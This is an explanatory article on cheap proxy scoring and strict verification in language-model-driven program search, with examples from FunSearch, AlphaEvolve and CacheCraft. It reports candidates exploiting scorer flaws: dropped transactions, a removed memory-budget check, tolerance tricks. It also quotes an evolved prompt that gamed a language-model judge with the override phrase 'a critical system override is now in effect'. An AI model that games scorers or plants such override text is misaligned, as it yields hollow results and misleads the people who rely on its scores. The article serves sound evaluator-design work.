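# Cheap scoring during search and strict verification of finalists in automated program and prompt search

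## What is being searched and why checking is split in two

In automated program search, a computer system writes many versions of a program, runs each one, scores the result and builds new versions from those that scored well. In the systems discussed here, a large language model writes the versions. The user may want the program itself (such as a better scheduling rule), a mathematical object that the program prints, or a prompt, meaning written instructions for another language model. Each version of any of these is called a *candidate*, and the *scorer* is the code, model or person that gives it a score or a verdict.

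The present form of the method comes from Google DeepMind. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) introduced FunSearch in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*. FunSearch repeatedly rewrote one short Python function and found new constructions for an open problem in combinatorics. A year and a half later, Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) extended the idea in *AlphaEvolve* to whole code files of up to hundreds of lines. AlphaEvolve used stronger models that needed thousands of proposals, while FunSearch had needed millions.

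In each turn of AlphaEvolve's loop, the controlling program draws a parent from the *archive*, the store of earlier candidates and their scores, along with a few other candidates as inspiration. It writes their code and scores into a prompt. The language model replies with an edit, which gives a passage of code to find and its replacement. The controller applies the edit to the parent, the scorer runs the resulting child, and the child goes into the archive with its score. FunSearch works much the same way. It favours high-scoring programs when it draws parents, and it discards any program that overruns its time or memory limit or returns an invalid output. A candidate's score therefore determines how often the language model sees its code and builds on it.

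The model may edit only the code that the user has marked as editable. The scorer stays fixed. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (Bérczi, 2026) calls it "immutable mathematics" because changing the scorer would change what the experiment means, whereas edits to the marked code change the search strategy.

### Why one scorer rarely does both jobs

The search has to try many candidates. FunSearch's results took on the order of a million samples from the language model. Scoring a million programs at one second each would take one processor under twelve days. At twenty minutes each, the upper limit that Novikov and colleagues give for FunSearch, it would take one processor 38 years, or the 150 processors of a typical FunSearch run about three months.

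The search also needs graded scores. Early in a run nearly every candidate is wrong, and a scorer that only marks candidates right or wrong gives all of those zero. Many scorers therefore award partial credit. Romera-Paredes and colleagues list a "rich" score among the conditions under which FunSearch works best. They put theorem proving outside its scope because nobody had a clear way to grade an unfinished proof.

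The final verdict on a candidate has to be right, because somebody will publish or run the few that leave the system. With so few to check, each verdict can take an hour or a week. Accurate checks are often slow. *Reinforced Generation of Combinatorial Structures* (2025), for example, describes a search for gadgets, small arrangements of variables and constraints used as building blocks in proofs that a problem is hard even to approximate. Scoring a gadget exactly essentially means solving MAX-k-CUT, the problem of dividing the points of a network into k groups so that as many links as possible run between groups. The time this takes grows exponentially with the number of variables. With three groups and a brute-force scorer, AlphaEvolve slowed down significantly at as few as 11 variables.

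Bérczi ran into the same difficulty with graphs. The task was to rebuild a graph from a set of partial copies, each missing one point, and the scorer had to check whether two graphs were the same apart from their labels. Fingerprints made this check fast, but two different graphs can share a fingerprint. Exact comparison removes that error but takes more computation, and Bérczi writes that the need for speed "forced an explicit staging of the evaluator".

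Sometimes no amount of computing would make the search-time scorer strict enough. In *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) looked for constructions that work for infinitely many primes. During the search they scored each construction on many large primes, which is quick and gives a graded score, but only a proof can show that a construction works for infinitely many.

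The usual response is to split the checking into two stages. A *cheap stage* scores all or most candidates during the search, using a *proxy score* in place of the *true objective*, which is what the user wants. A *strict stage* then applies the exact, resource-intensive or human check to a few *finalists*.

### A small example

Suppose the true objective is a fast routine that correctly sorts any list of whole numbers. The quick scoring stage runs each candidate on ten random lists of eight different numbers. The score for each list starts at 1 and drops by one seventh for every adjacent pair in the output that is in the wrong order. The candidate's score is the average over the ten lists, or zero if it takes longer than a hundredth of a second on any list. The *gate*, the score needed to go further, is 0.9.

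All this takes a fraction of a second and gives useful grades. A routine that returns its input unchanged scores about 0.5, and one that sorts most of the list scores higher.

The strict stage checks that the output holds exactly the same numbers as the input, in sorted order, for every possible input pattern. If a routine works only by comparing numbers, its behavior depends only on which entries are larger, smaller or equal, and eight entries allow 545,835 such patterns. Checking them all takes more than fifty thousand times the work of the scoring stage and covers only lists of length eight, so the user needs a proof to cover lists of every length.

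Consider five candidates:

- A correct merge sort scores 1.0 and survives the strict stage.
- The routine that returns its input untouched scores about 0.5 and stops at the gate.
- A bubble sort, which sweeps through the list swapping neighbours that are out of order, makes one sweep too few. It fails only when the smallest number comes last. None of the ten random lists has that form about one time in four, and then the routine scores a perfect 1.0. Even when it fails on a list it loses only one seventh of a point there, so it clears the gate almost regardless.
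- A routine that returns an empty list has no neighbouring pairs in the wrong order. It scores 1.0.
- A correct routine, the fastest of all on long lists, spends a moment setting up its workspace, overruns the time limit and gets zero.

### The four outcomes of a cheap check

A candidate is either good or bad by the strict stage's standard, and the scoring stage either passes or rejects it, which gives four cases.

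| | Cheap stage passes it | Cheap stage rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| **Good candidate** | Correct pass (merge sort) | False rejection (slow set-up) |
| **Bad candidate** | Slip-through (short bubble sort, empty list) | Correct rejection (untouched input) |

The *slip-through rate* is the share of candidates accepted by the scoring stage that strict verification rejects. A *false rejection* is a good candidate that the scoring stage discards.

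It is easy to confuse the slip-through rate with the chance that a bad candidate passes, and the two can be very far apart. Take 1,000 candidates of which 20 are good. Let the cheap stage pass 90% of the good ones and only 5% of the bad ones. Then 18 good and 49 bad candidates go through, and the slip-through rate is 49 out of 67, or 73%, although the cheap stage judged 949 of the 1,000 correctly. If half of the candidates had been good, the same check would have passed 450 good and 25 bad ones, for a slip-through rate of about 5%. In general, where g is the share of good candidates, a the chance that a good one passes and b the chance that a bad one passes:

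slip-through rate = (1 − g)b / (ga + (1 − g)b)

The rate therefore depends on both the scorer and the population of candidates, so a figure from one search does not carry over to a search with a weaker model or a harder problem. It also depends on which accepted candidates the strict stage examines. Finalists usually come from the very top of the ranking, where the rate may be quite different from the rate among all accepted candidates.

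False rejections are harder to count because rejected candidates don't normally reach the strict stage. To estimate how many there are, a user has to run a sample of rejected candidates through that stage. Few users have a reason to do this while the search still seems to be making progress.

### Exploits, ordinary mistakes and noise

Bad candidates slip through for different reasons, and the remedies differ too.

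The short bubble sort is an ordinary mistake. It earns its score by sorting, and its defect lies where the ten lists happen not to reach. More lists, or better chosen ones, would expose it. The routine that returns an empty list is an *exploit*: its proxy score is high because of a flaw in the scorer, and it does nothing for the true objective. Ten thousand more lists would leave its score at 1.0. Only a repair to the scorer, here a check that no numbers have gone missing, brings it down. (A routine that merely stored the answers to ten fixed lists would also be an exploit, though fresh lists would catch that one.)

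*Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) reports a real case similar to the empty list. It ran three search methods on a task where the program must put 100 database transactions in an order that finishes quickly. The scorer checked that the returned order contained no repeats or invalid entries, but not that it included all 100 transactions. The highest-scoring program scheduled only one transaction in each workload and scored 21,277. Only one method's winner scheduled every transaction, and it scored 4,386.

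A program can exploit the scoring even if the language model that wrote it didn't mean to cheat. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (Poudel, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for rules that decide which parts of a language model's working memory to discard when space is short. One edit removed the few characters of code that cut the list of entries down to the permitted number. The rule then kept the entire memory and got an artificially high score, since a model answers well when nothing has been discarded. The edit could easily have been an accident, but the high score would make the program an attractive parent either way.

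Even a scorer with no flaw can give noisy results. Its score for the same program varies between measurements if it times the program on a busy machine or tests it on a random sample. Repeated measurement reduces this noise but does not remove an exploit. The transaction task had both problems. Each evaluation drew one random workload, so Oved and colleagues re-scored each run's best program to remove the effect of a lucky draw. The one-transaction program kept its lead because skipping transactions improves the score on every workload.

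Noise alone can make a search appear to improve steadily. Patel and Patel (2026), in *EvoRank*, used a language model to evolve the training objective of a system that ranks hotels in search results. Scores rose steadily on the small set of queries that steered the search. On about 60,000 queries the search had not used, the best evolved objective beat its starting point by only 0.0002 on a quality scale that runs to 1, a difference indistinguishable from zero. Most components of the evolved objective contributed less than 0.005, while the steering score was uncertain by 0.007 to 0.009 in either direction, so "picking the best score means picking luck". When they enlarged the scoring part of the steering set from 1,600 to 6,000 queries, the noise halved and the gain that survived on fresh queries tripled.

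An archive can make this worse because many systems score a candidate once and store the result, so a lucky score remains until an even luckier one replaces it. Li (2026), in *Verifier Noise Is a Temperature*, distinguishes a candidate's true quality, which unlimited evaluation would reveal, from its noisy score, and shows that a stored score drifts upward whether or not true quality improves.

### Steering the search or judging its results

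"Staged" or "two-step" evaluation can refer to two quite different arrangements. A reader can distinguish them by checking whether the later stage's score reaches the archive.

In an *in-loop cascade*, candidates that pass a quick test go on to a more demanding one while the search is still running, and the second result helps decide which candidates become parents. AlphaEvolve's optional evaluation cascade works this way. The memory-eviction search by Poudel and colleagues first checks that a candidate's code loads, then runs it on a small fraction of a benchmark (2% in the main run). If the candidate does well enough, it runs on a second, held-out portion (5%). The score stored in the archive is 0.25 times the first benchmark result plus 0.75 times the second, so the second result has three times the weight of the first in steering the search.

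In *end-of-search verification*, the strict stage only determines what the user accepts, and its results are not fed back into the search. FunSearch used this approach for bin packing, the problem of fitting items into as few containers as possible. Romera-Paredes and colleagues evolved packing rules on generated examples of one size, then tested them after the search ended on four standard collections of increasing size. On the largest, the evolved rule used 2.47% more containers than a theoretical lower bound, compared with 4.94% for the common "best fit" rule. Because those collections were not used to select the rule, the gap is fair evidence that the rule works beyond its training examples.

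That independence is the main argument for keeping the strict stage out of the search loop. *Toward Self-Evolving Geospatial Algorithms* (Lou, Luo and Meng, 2026) evolved a method for dividing maps into regions using only simulated maps whose correct division was known. The researchers then froze the algorithm and tested it on 11 real datasets, using quality measures that the search had not used. They argue that if the real data had guided the search, the same numbers would have been both target and test and would "tell us less than they appear to".

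The drawback of leaving the strict check to the end is that it can only select from what the search found. In a second paper, *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) re-ran programs from the transaction task and checked how many transactions each one placed. In the worst run, the 69 highest-scoring distinct programs all used the same exploit, and over a third of all candidates had the exploit's score. A strict check of the top ten or even fifty finalists would have correctly rejected them all, leaving the user without a valid program from that run. Rejecting the first such program during the search would have kept it from becoming a parent.

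A system can use both arrangements. The memory-eviction search did, running a full evaluation after the cascade finished. Patel and Patel audited on fresh queries only after the search, and as a next step they suggest promoting the survivors of the small test to full-scale scoring before selection. The queries used for that scoring would then be part of the search, so the final audit would need different ones.

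## How a staged evaluator processes a candidate

CacheCraft, the system that Poudel and colleagues built to search for memory-eviction rules, is a good example because they published its gates, thresholds and running times. Each candidate is a short Python module that scores every token (a word or part of a word) in a long text and returns the positions of the tokens that a language model should keep in memory. The proxy score runs from 0 to 100 and comes from RULER, a benchmark with 13 kinds of long-text task. The test model scores about 96 when it discards nothing.

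In outline, CacheCraft handles a candidate like this:

```
process(candidate):

    # Stage 0: is it a working program at all?
    if the code does not parse or its imports fail:
        reject as "invalid code"

    # Stage 1: small sample
    run the candidate on 2% of the benchmark
    if any output breaks the contract:
        reject as "invalid output"
    S1 = score on the small sample
    if S1 < 45:
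        reject as "low quality"

    # Stage 2: larger sample
    run the candidate on a held-out 5% of the benchmark
    if any output breaks the contract:
        reject as "invalid output"
    S2 = score on the larger sample

    # Archive
    fitness = 0.25 * S1 + 0.75 * S2
    if the candidate's place in the archive is empty,
       or holds a program with lower fitness:
        store the candidate there
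```

A rejected candidate never enters the archive, so it cannot become a parent.

AlphaEvolve has an optional version of the same structure, which Novikov and colleagues call an "evaluation cascade (hypothesis testing)". The user supplies sets of test cases of increasing difficulty, and a candidate reaches a set only if it did well enough on all the earlier ones. A small-scale run before the main tests removes broken programs. Google Cloud's *Logical architecture of an evaluation harness for AlphaEvolve*, part of a guide for outside developers, divides the work into three gates. Validation checks the code without running its main logic, verification runs it on functional tests, and evaluation measures how well it performs. CacheCraft's Stage 0 corresponds roughly to validation, its output contract to verification, and its two benchmark scores to evaluation.

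### Syntax and imports

The first gate receives the text of the child program and tests only whether it loads. CacheCraft's Stage 0 assigns no score, and nearly every well-formed edit passes it. Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns* lists more checks before full execution: static analysis, code-quality checks, security review and checks on outside libraries. A program that fails skips the remaining gates and receives a flat penalty, such as −10,000 (or minus a trillion, in the harness description). The harness should also log the type of failure to help with later debugging of the search.

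Importing a Python module runs its top-level code, so even an import check needs a sandbox. A syntax check also doesn't show whether an edit stayed inside the code marked as editable. CacheCraft runs on OpenEvolve, an open-source engine. The version that Poudel and colleagues used did not enforce those markers, and its default prompt did not mention them to the language model. The researchers propose a patch of about ten lines that rejects any edit that targets code outside the markers.

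Parsing is a weak test when the candidate is a large program. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) evolved coding agents, which are programs that use a language model to write and repair software. Each agent produces its successor by editing its own code, and these edits can easily break it. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source projects, only 51.3% of the new agents could still edit a codebase. The first gate therefore tests behavior by having each agent attempt ten tasks, and only those that can still edit code go on.

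### The output contract

An output contract lists the properties that every legitimate output must have, whether the candidate is good or bad. In CacheCraft, the candidate must return exactly as many positions as the memory budget allows, with no repeats and none outside the text. Poudel and colleagues tightened the contract after an edit kept the entire memory.

A staged evaluator records a candidate that violates the output requirements as "invalid output", not as low quality. A low score means that a candidate works badly, whereas the score of an invalid output is meaningless and may be very high. The evaluator therefore has to check validity before scoring, and repeat the check at every stage, since a program may produce valid output on the small sample and invalid output on the larger one.

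A contract check can detect only violations of the conditions it lists. Some CacheCraft candidates keep or discard whole blocks of tokens, so the contract can't require them to keep an exact number of tokens. Instead, it requires that the kept positions be unique and in range, that there be at least one, and that every text in a batch keep the same number. A rule that kept every block would meet these conditions. Enforcing the budget therefore depends on the code that selects the blocks, which the edits must not be able to change.

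*Barbarians at the Gate* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applies OpenEvolve to problems in computer systems and classifies the common failures using 420 run records that a language model labelled. An early stage rejects programs that do not compile or that exceed their resource limits. Programs that ignore a constraint, fit only the test workloads or exploit a loophole are harder to catch because they run without error and often score well. The paper advises combining several signals, such as correctness, efficiency and robustness, and adding tests written to catch programs that cheat.

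Google Cloud's verification gate is more graded than CacheCraft's contract. It scores a program by the fraction of functional tests it passes, so a program that passes four out of five gets 0.8. If the scorer returned no score for that program, AlphaEvolve would ignore it. However, Google Cloud's *Quantify the optimization target* recommends making correctness a hard gate, with a failure score for any wrong program, however fast it is. The two pieces of advice are compatible if partial credit only ranks broken programs against one another. A fast sorting routine that passes four of the five tests should then rank above one that passes a single test and below every correct routine, with no credit for its speed.

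### The small sample

CacheCraft's Stage 1 takes 60 to 90 seconds, while the language model needs about 30 seconds to write an edit.

The scaled run made 1,500 proposals, of which about 12%, or roughly 180 programs, survived the whole cascade and entered the archive. Where the others dropped out is less certain, because Poudel and colleagues give two figures for the share that passes Stage 1: about 12% in their account of computing costs and 30 to 40% in their description of the search engine. If the higher figure applies to the scaled run, something after Stage 1 must have removed about two thirds of the candidates that passed it.

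A small sample of tasks can mislead through bad luck or because it covers too little. The Darwin Gödel Machine's first ten SWE-bench tasks all come from one project, the web framework Django. The next 50 are split evenly between Django and Sphinx, a tool for writing documentation. This narrow coverage hardly matters for testing whether an agent can still edit code. It matters more when the score on all 60 tasks determines which agents become parents, because an edit that helped only with Django could improve the result on 35 of them. In this case, the gains extended to another benchmark. The best agent from the SWE-bench run solved 28.9% of Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, compared with 14.2% for the starting agent.

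Cheng and colleagues saw the opposite result in one of their tasks, scheduling jobs on cheap cloud machines that the provider can take back at any time. When they scored candidates on a single pattern of machine availability, the evolved rules did worse on workloads outside the evaluation set. They recommend broad test sets that include edge cases. In a staged evaluator, this advice also applies to the small sample, because a candidate rejected there is never tested on the larger one.

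### The larger evaluation

Candidates that pass Stage 1 go on to Stage 2, which takes 300 to 450 seconds, about five times as long. Poudel and colleagues estimate that the cascade cuts computation about eightfold. The fraction of the benchmark used differed between runs, and the paper reports it inconsistently. The main run's summary gives 5%, while the reproducibility notes give 10% for all but one group of runs.

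The weights in the archive fitness are roughly proportional to the stages' sample sizes. If Stage 1 uses 2% of the benchmark and Stage 2 uses 5%, a plain average over all the questions would give the stages weights of about 0.29 and 0.71, close to CacheCraft's 0.25 and 0.75. Leaning towards Stage 2 also makes sense because the survivors' Stage 1 scores are too high on average. Every survivor had to score at least 45 in Stage 1, and some did so by luck, but this gate did not filter their Stage 2 scores.

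CacheCraft uses RULER in both stages, so a flaw in RULER's scoring would affect both. Cheng and colleagues recommend a cascade in which each stage is closer to reality than the last. A designer might start with a simple cost formula, then use increasingly detailed simulators, then an emulator, and finally the real system. For a computer network, the simulators could model whole sessions first and individual packets later.

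Google Cloud gives similar advice in its guide, which lists four ways to produce a score: direct calculation, timing on real hardware, simulation and testing on held-out data. Many deployments combine two of them, using a quick method to guide the search and a more demanding one to confirm the winners. Google Cloud suggests keeping each evaluation to about ten minutes, with a quick check on every candidate and the full evaluation only for promising ones. Novikov and colleagues consider up to about 100 hours of computing per candidate feasible, but only if many machines share the work; finishing in ten minutes would take 600 machines.

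A language model can also do part of the scoring. In AlphaEvolve, separate model calls can grade a quality that is hard to put into code, such as simplicity, and the user can add the grade to the other scores or use it to discard programs that fail. Google Cloud warns against using a model's raw grades as the live score, because they are slow, noisy and easy to game. It suggests having an expert pick the better output in many pairs, fitting a simple statistical model to those choices and using the fitted formula as the score.

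### Entry to the archive

The last step submits the candidate and its scores to the archive. CacheCraft's archive is a grid with one axis for program length and another for how much a program's code differs from that of other programs. CacheCraft compares the candidate only with the program already in its cell, and replaces that program only if the candidate's fitness is strictly higher. An unusual program with a moderate score can therefore enter the archive even though a better program of a common type may be rejected.

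The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps every agent that can still edit code, whatever its score. Its successor, described in *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), lets agents rewrite both the part that solves tasks and the procedure that produces new agents. It keeps agents in much the same way. *Beneath the Surface* (2026), which compares such systems, notes that a new agent does not have to meet any threshold relative to its parent's score.

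Most errors at this step are clerical, such as two processes scoring the same program or a program becoming a parent before its scores arrive. Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference* describes a lock that prevents both. One worker holds the program during evaluation, and the program joins the selection pool only after that worker submits its scores.

The information the archive stores with each score also matters. Google Cloud's harness returns an overall score, the separate measurements behind it, and a text description of any failure, which can go into later prompts. The description "failed three tests on empty input" is more useful to the language model than a score of 0.7 alone.

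### Choosing a threshold

A gate on a small sample makes both kinds of error, and the threshold sets the balance between them. Suppose that a good agent solves half of all tasks and a weak one solves 30%, and that the gate requires a success rate above 40%. If the tasks are independent draws, the chances of passing are:

| Gate | Good agent passes | Weak agent passes |
|---|---|---|
| At least 5 of 10 tasks | 62% | 15% |
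| At least 3 of 10 tasks | 95% | 62% |
| At least 25 of 60 tasks | 92% | 4% |

With ten tasks, a gate above 40% discards more than a third of the good agents. Lowering the gate to three of the ten tasks keeps nearly all of them but also lets through most of the weak agents, which take up time at the next stage. Sixty tasks are enough to separate good agents from weak ones well. It therefore makes sense to set the early gate low and leave finer distinctions to a later stage with enough tasks.

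The Darwin Gödel Machine used a 40% threshold on both benchmarks. On Polyglot, an agent had to exceed 40% on the first ten tasks to reach the next 50. On SWE-bench, the threshold applied after 60 tasks, and an agent that passed it went on to 200 tasks if it was also among the two best in the archive. Zhang and colleagues chose 40% by rule of thumb after seeing how noisy their preliminary runs were. The figures in the table suggest that this was reasonable for 60 tasks but strict for ten. However, the actual Polyglot gate used the same ten tasks each time, which may have been easier or harder than average.

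Unlike a fixed threshold, the top-two rule adapts as agents improve. The first agent solved only 20% of SWE-bench, so early in the run 40% was out of reach and no agent got the 200-task test. Later, when more agents exceeded 40%, the rule still limited the longer test to the leaders. This limit was worthwhile because 60 tasks cost about $350 per agent and the other 140 would have added roughly $800.

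A gate that required each child to beat its parent would also adapt, but it could cut off good lines of descent. The ancestry of the best SWE-bench agent includes two agents, at steps 4 and 56, that scored lower than their parents. This gate would have rejected both, though one lineage from one run cannot show how common such dips are.

CacheCraft's threshold of 45 was lenient in the main run. The starting program scored about 91 on the full benchmark, so an edit failed only if it cut the score by about half. In another run, which started from a very different rule, no candidate passed the same threshold in 500 steps, and the best scored 6.2. Since nothing entered the archive, a score of 6.2 gave the search no more guidance than a score of zero. Poudel and colleagues attribute the failure to the gap between the two kinds of rule, which small edits rarely bridge. The threshold may also have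 contributed, but one run with one threshold is not enough to separate the two causes.

To set the gate, a user can score the starting program several times on the small sample, note how much the scores vary, and choose a threshold far enough below them that an equally good child would rarely fail. OpenEvolve leaves both this threshold and the time limits to the user. One sample configuration allows 30 seconds for quick validation and 120 for full evaluation. Like the limit that rejected the slow-starting sorting routine, these limits can discard good candidates, so they are also worth checking against the starting program.

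### Comparing candidates that stopped at different stages

Some candidates have a score from ten tasks and others from 60 or 200. If they share an archive, the search needs a way to rank them.

CacheCraft takes the simplest approach and admits only candidates that finished every stage to its archive. All the scores in the archive therefore come from the same tests, but the search can't use any information from candidates that nearly finished.

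The Darwin Gödel Machine admits candidates that stopped early, which makes its ranking harder. It draws parents in proportion to a weight,

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

where a is the agent's performance and n is the number of its children that can still edit code. The first factor favours strong agents and the second favours those that have had few children. Nothing in the formula reflects how many tasks produced a.

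For example, two agents evaluated on Polyglot might both have no children. Agent A solves four of the first ten tasks and fails the gate, so its evaluation stops. Agent B solves five, passes the gate, and solves 13 of the next 50, for a total of 18 out of 60. If a is the share of attempted tasks solved, it is 0.4 for A and 0.3 for B. A's weight is then 0.27 and B's is 0.12, so A is more than twice as likely to become a parent despite failing the gate. B did better on the ten tasks both attempted, and its score is lower only because it also includes the next 50.

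*Hyperagents* counts every unattempted task as a failure. A would then have four out of 60 and a weight of about 0.01, a ninth of B's. This corrects the order of A and B but makes A look far worse than the evidence warrants. The effect is stronger when one agent has to learn two jobs. In one experiment, the agents had to predict whether a conference would accept a paper and design reward functions for training a simulated robot. An agent that failed the first test in either job was tested no further in either. If it judged eight of the first ten papers correctly but never produced a reward function that compiled, its record on the training papers would be eight out of 100.

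Zero is a safe failure score only when no working candidate can score below it. Google Cloud recommends negative running time as a score for speed, so that higher is better. Every working program then scores below zero, yet the harness description pairs its flat penalty with "zero-valued performance scores". A search that keeps the best program on each measure would have to exclude failed programs first, or it would keep one of them as the fastest. The penalty can also be too small. With running time in milliseconds, a correct program that takes 12 seconds scores −12,000, which is worse than a −10,000 penalty for code that doesn't parse. A penalty of minus a trillion avoids that problem.

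When a cascade moves from a simulator to a real system, the two stages may score candidates on different scales. If the simulator is optimistic, a candidate that was only simulated may appear to beat one measured on the real system. An average like CacheCraft's would not help, since it is valid only if both stages measure the same thing. Cheng and colleagues suggest refining the simulator until its figures match those of the real system. Until then, it is safer to compare simulated scores only with one another.

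## Why search finds the errors in a cheap scorer

The scorer used during search saves time by rounding numbers, checking only a few points, running a smaller version of the problem, or predicting a result instead of measuring it. These shortcuts may hardly matter for a typical candidate. But a search returns the highest-scoring candidate out of thousands, and its score may reflect an error in its favour as much as real quality.

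The harm depends on the kind of error. A *steady bias* favours a whole class of candidates, such as long programs or large molecules, and unlike noise, it stays the same on every measurement. A *hole* is a region where the proxy score can rise with no gain in the true objective, which is how exploits get their high scores.

### Six shortcuts and their errors

| Shortcut | Main kind of error | Example |
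|---|---|---|
| Numerical tolerance | Hole | Points so close together that different distances look equal |
| Continuous condition checked at sampled points | Hole if the points are fixed, partly noise if each evaluation draws new ones | A function that dips below zero between the points |
| Few test cases | Noise if the cases change, steady bias or hole if they don't | A program that works only for the sizes tested |
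| Reduced scale | Steady bias | A coarse simulation that flatters one type of design |
| Learned surrogate | Small errors near its training data, holes far from it | A high predicted brightness for a dim protein |
| Language-model judge | All three | A text that gives the judge orders |

Computers store most numbers to about 16 digits, so a scorer that checks whether two lengths are equal usually has to accept a small difference. A candidate can exploit this by making the relevant quantities as small as the tolerance, or so large that rounding errors become large too. Georgiev and colleagues guarded against both in their AlphaEvolve experiments. One problem asked for seven infinitely long cylinders of equal radius that all touch one another. The search could have exploited rounding errors by making the cylinders nearly parallel, so the scorer required every contact to lie inside a cube 100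 units wide. In a search for sets of points that contain no convex polygon of a given size, a set scored minus infinity if two of its points were too close together or three were too nearly in line. For a problem about how many points can lie on how many lines, they allowed only whole-number coordinates and rational slopes, which a computer can check exactly.

A scorer that checks a condition only at sampled points can miss violations between them. Suppose a function must be positive everywhere between 0 and 1, and the scorer checks it at 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on. The function cos(200πx) equals 1 at all of those points but −1 halfway between them. Georgiev and colleagues list positivity conditions checked only at separate points among the loopholes that AlphaEvolve found. Testing new random points in each evaluation would expose the cosine immediately, but it would often miss violations confined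 to a small part of the range. A function that is negative on 0.1% of the range passes a test at 100 random points about nine times out of ten.

A small set of test cases also has gaps. One AlphaEvolve task, from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, was to cover an n × n grid with as few rectangular tiles as possible, leaving exactly one square uncovered in each row and column. The prompt asked for a program that works for every n, but the scorer tested only values of n that are perfect squares. AlphaEvolve found programs that were optimal for all perfect squares but only some other values of n. These programs don't look like cheating, because they do exactly what the score rewards.

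Running a smaller or coarser version of the task usually shifts some scores more than others, which can change the ranking. *Janus* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) searched for layouts of an optical component that sends two wavelengths of light to different outputs. The error of a coarse simulation depended on the type of layout, so a search guided by that simulation alone would favour the types whose scores it inflates.

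A learned surrogate is a model trained on past results to predict the score of a new candidate. Its predictions have some support near its training examples but very little far from them, where a search tends to go.

Language-model judges combine all three kinds of error. A judge may grade the same text differently on two occasions, consistently prefer a certain style, and be manipulated by the text it is grading. In one of Georgiev and colleagues' experiments, AlphaEvolve had to solve a logic puzzle by writing a question for weaker language models to answer. One evolved question contained the statement "a critical system override is now in effect" and an instruction to tell the truth. It earned a perfect score without any of the reasoning the puzzle was meant to require.

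### The equidistant polygon

The clearest example of search exploiting a scorer's tolerance involves a problem from the mathematician Paul Erdős, who asked whether every convex polygon has a vertex with no four other vertices at the same distance from it. A counterexample would be a convex polygon in which every vertex has four others equally far away. Mathematicians had already found polygons in which every vertex has three, and Georgiev and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to search for one with four.

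The first scorer treated distances as equal if they agreed to a high numerical precision. AlphaEvolve quickly placed many of the points so close together that the scorer counted their different distances as equal.

A convex polygon with eight vertices is enough to show why this works. The polygon is long and thin, with four vertices clustered tightly at each end, and each cluster bends slightly outwards to keep the polygon convex. From any vertex, the four at the far end are all at nearly the same distance. If each cluster is narrower than the tolerance, the scorer accepts the polygon as a counterexample to Erdős's question.

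A tighter tolerance would not have solved the problem. Going from a billionth to a trillionth only requires clusters a thousand times smaller, which the search can easily produce until it reaches the limits of the computer's arithmetic. Testing the scorer on random polygons would not have revealed the problem either, because random points almost never form clusters that small. The scorer might well have made no mistakes on a million random polygons.

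The repaired scorer penalized polygons whose vertices were crowded together. It first rescaled each polygon so that its two farthest points were 1 unit apart. For each vertex, it then sorted the distances to all the others, took the four consecutive distances that were closest in value, and measured how far they deviated from their mean, as a ratio. Finally, it divided this error by the square of the polygon's shortest side.

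The scorer divides by the square of the gap between points for a geometric reason. If two points lie side by side at a distance of about 1 from a vertex, with a gap s between them, their distances from the vertex can differ by as little as s²/2. Halving the gap can therefore cut the mismatch to a quarter, and dividing by s² cancels that gain. With this scorer, AlphaEvolve found polygons in which every vertex has three others at equal distance, but none with four.

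### The optimizer's curse

Even if a scorer has no systematic errors, noise alone tends to make the winner look better than it is. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, described this effect in decision analysis, where somebody estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. Even if each estimate is unbiased, meaning neither too high nor too low on average, the highest one was probably raised by luck, so the chosen option's true value will on average fall short of it.

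In Smith and Winkler's illustration, three options each have a true value of zero, and each estimate has a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, all of it error. This overestimate shrinks as the true values move further apart. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected some faulty simulation figures in the paper, but this pattern held. It matters late in a search, when many candidates are small edits of the same parent and have nearly the same true value, so which one ranks first depends largely on luck.

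To see the size of the effect in a large search, suppose each of 10,000 candidates has a true value V, and the scorer outputs P = V + E, where the error E is independent of V. Both V and E are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

1. The variances of independent quantities add up, so P has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41.
2. The largest of 10,000 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 3.85 standard deviations above the mean. The highest proxy score is therefore about 3.85 × 1.41 = 5.45.
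3. V and E have the same distribution and contribute to P in the same way. Given only their sum, the best guess is that each supplied half of it. The winner's expected true value is therefore 5.45 / 2, or about 2.72.

The best candidate by true value would average 3.85, so the noise costs the user about 1.1 standard deviations of quality. The winner's score also overstates its true value by 2.72. A longer search makes both numbers worse, although the winner itself keeps improving:

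| Candidates | Highest proxy score | True value of that candidate | Highest true value present |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 3.85 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.88 | 3.44 | 4.86 |

Measuring each candidate more accurately can help as much as searching more candidates. Averaging four independent measurements of each candidate halves the standard deviation of the error. With 10,000 candidates, this raises the winner's expected true value to 3.44, the same as measuring a million candidates once each.

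Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that errors are independent of true value. For normal distributions, they show that the expected true value at a high proxy score is that score times

(a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

where a is the variance of the true value, b is the variance of the error and c is their covariance, which is negative if worse candidates tend to get more flattering errors. With a = b and c = 0 this gives the one half in step 3.

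They point out that when true values vary more than errors, a negative covariance raises the expected true value at any given proxy score. But a search fixes the number of candidates, not the score they reach, and a negative covariance also narrows the spread of proxy scores. With both variances at 1, the factor stays at one half whatever the covariance, and the top-scoring of 10,000 candidates has an expected true value of 3.85 × √((1 + c)/2). At c = −0.5 that is 1.93, well below the 2.72 for independent errors. A scorer that overrates bad candidates therefore does more damage than one with random errors of the same size.

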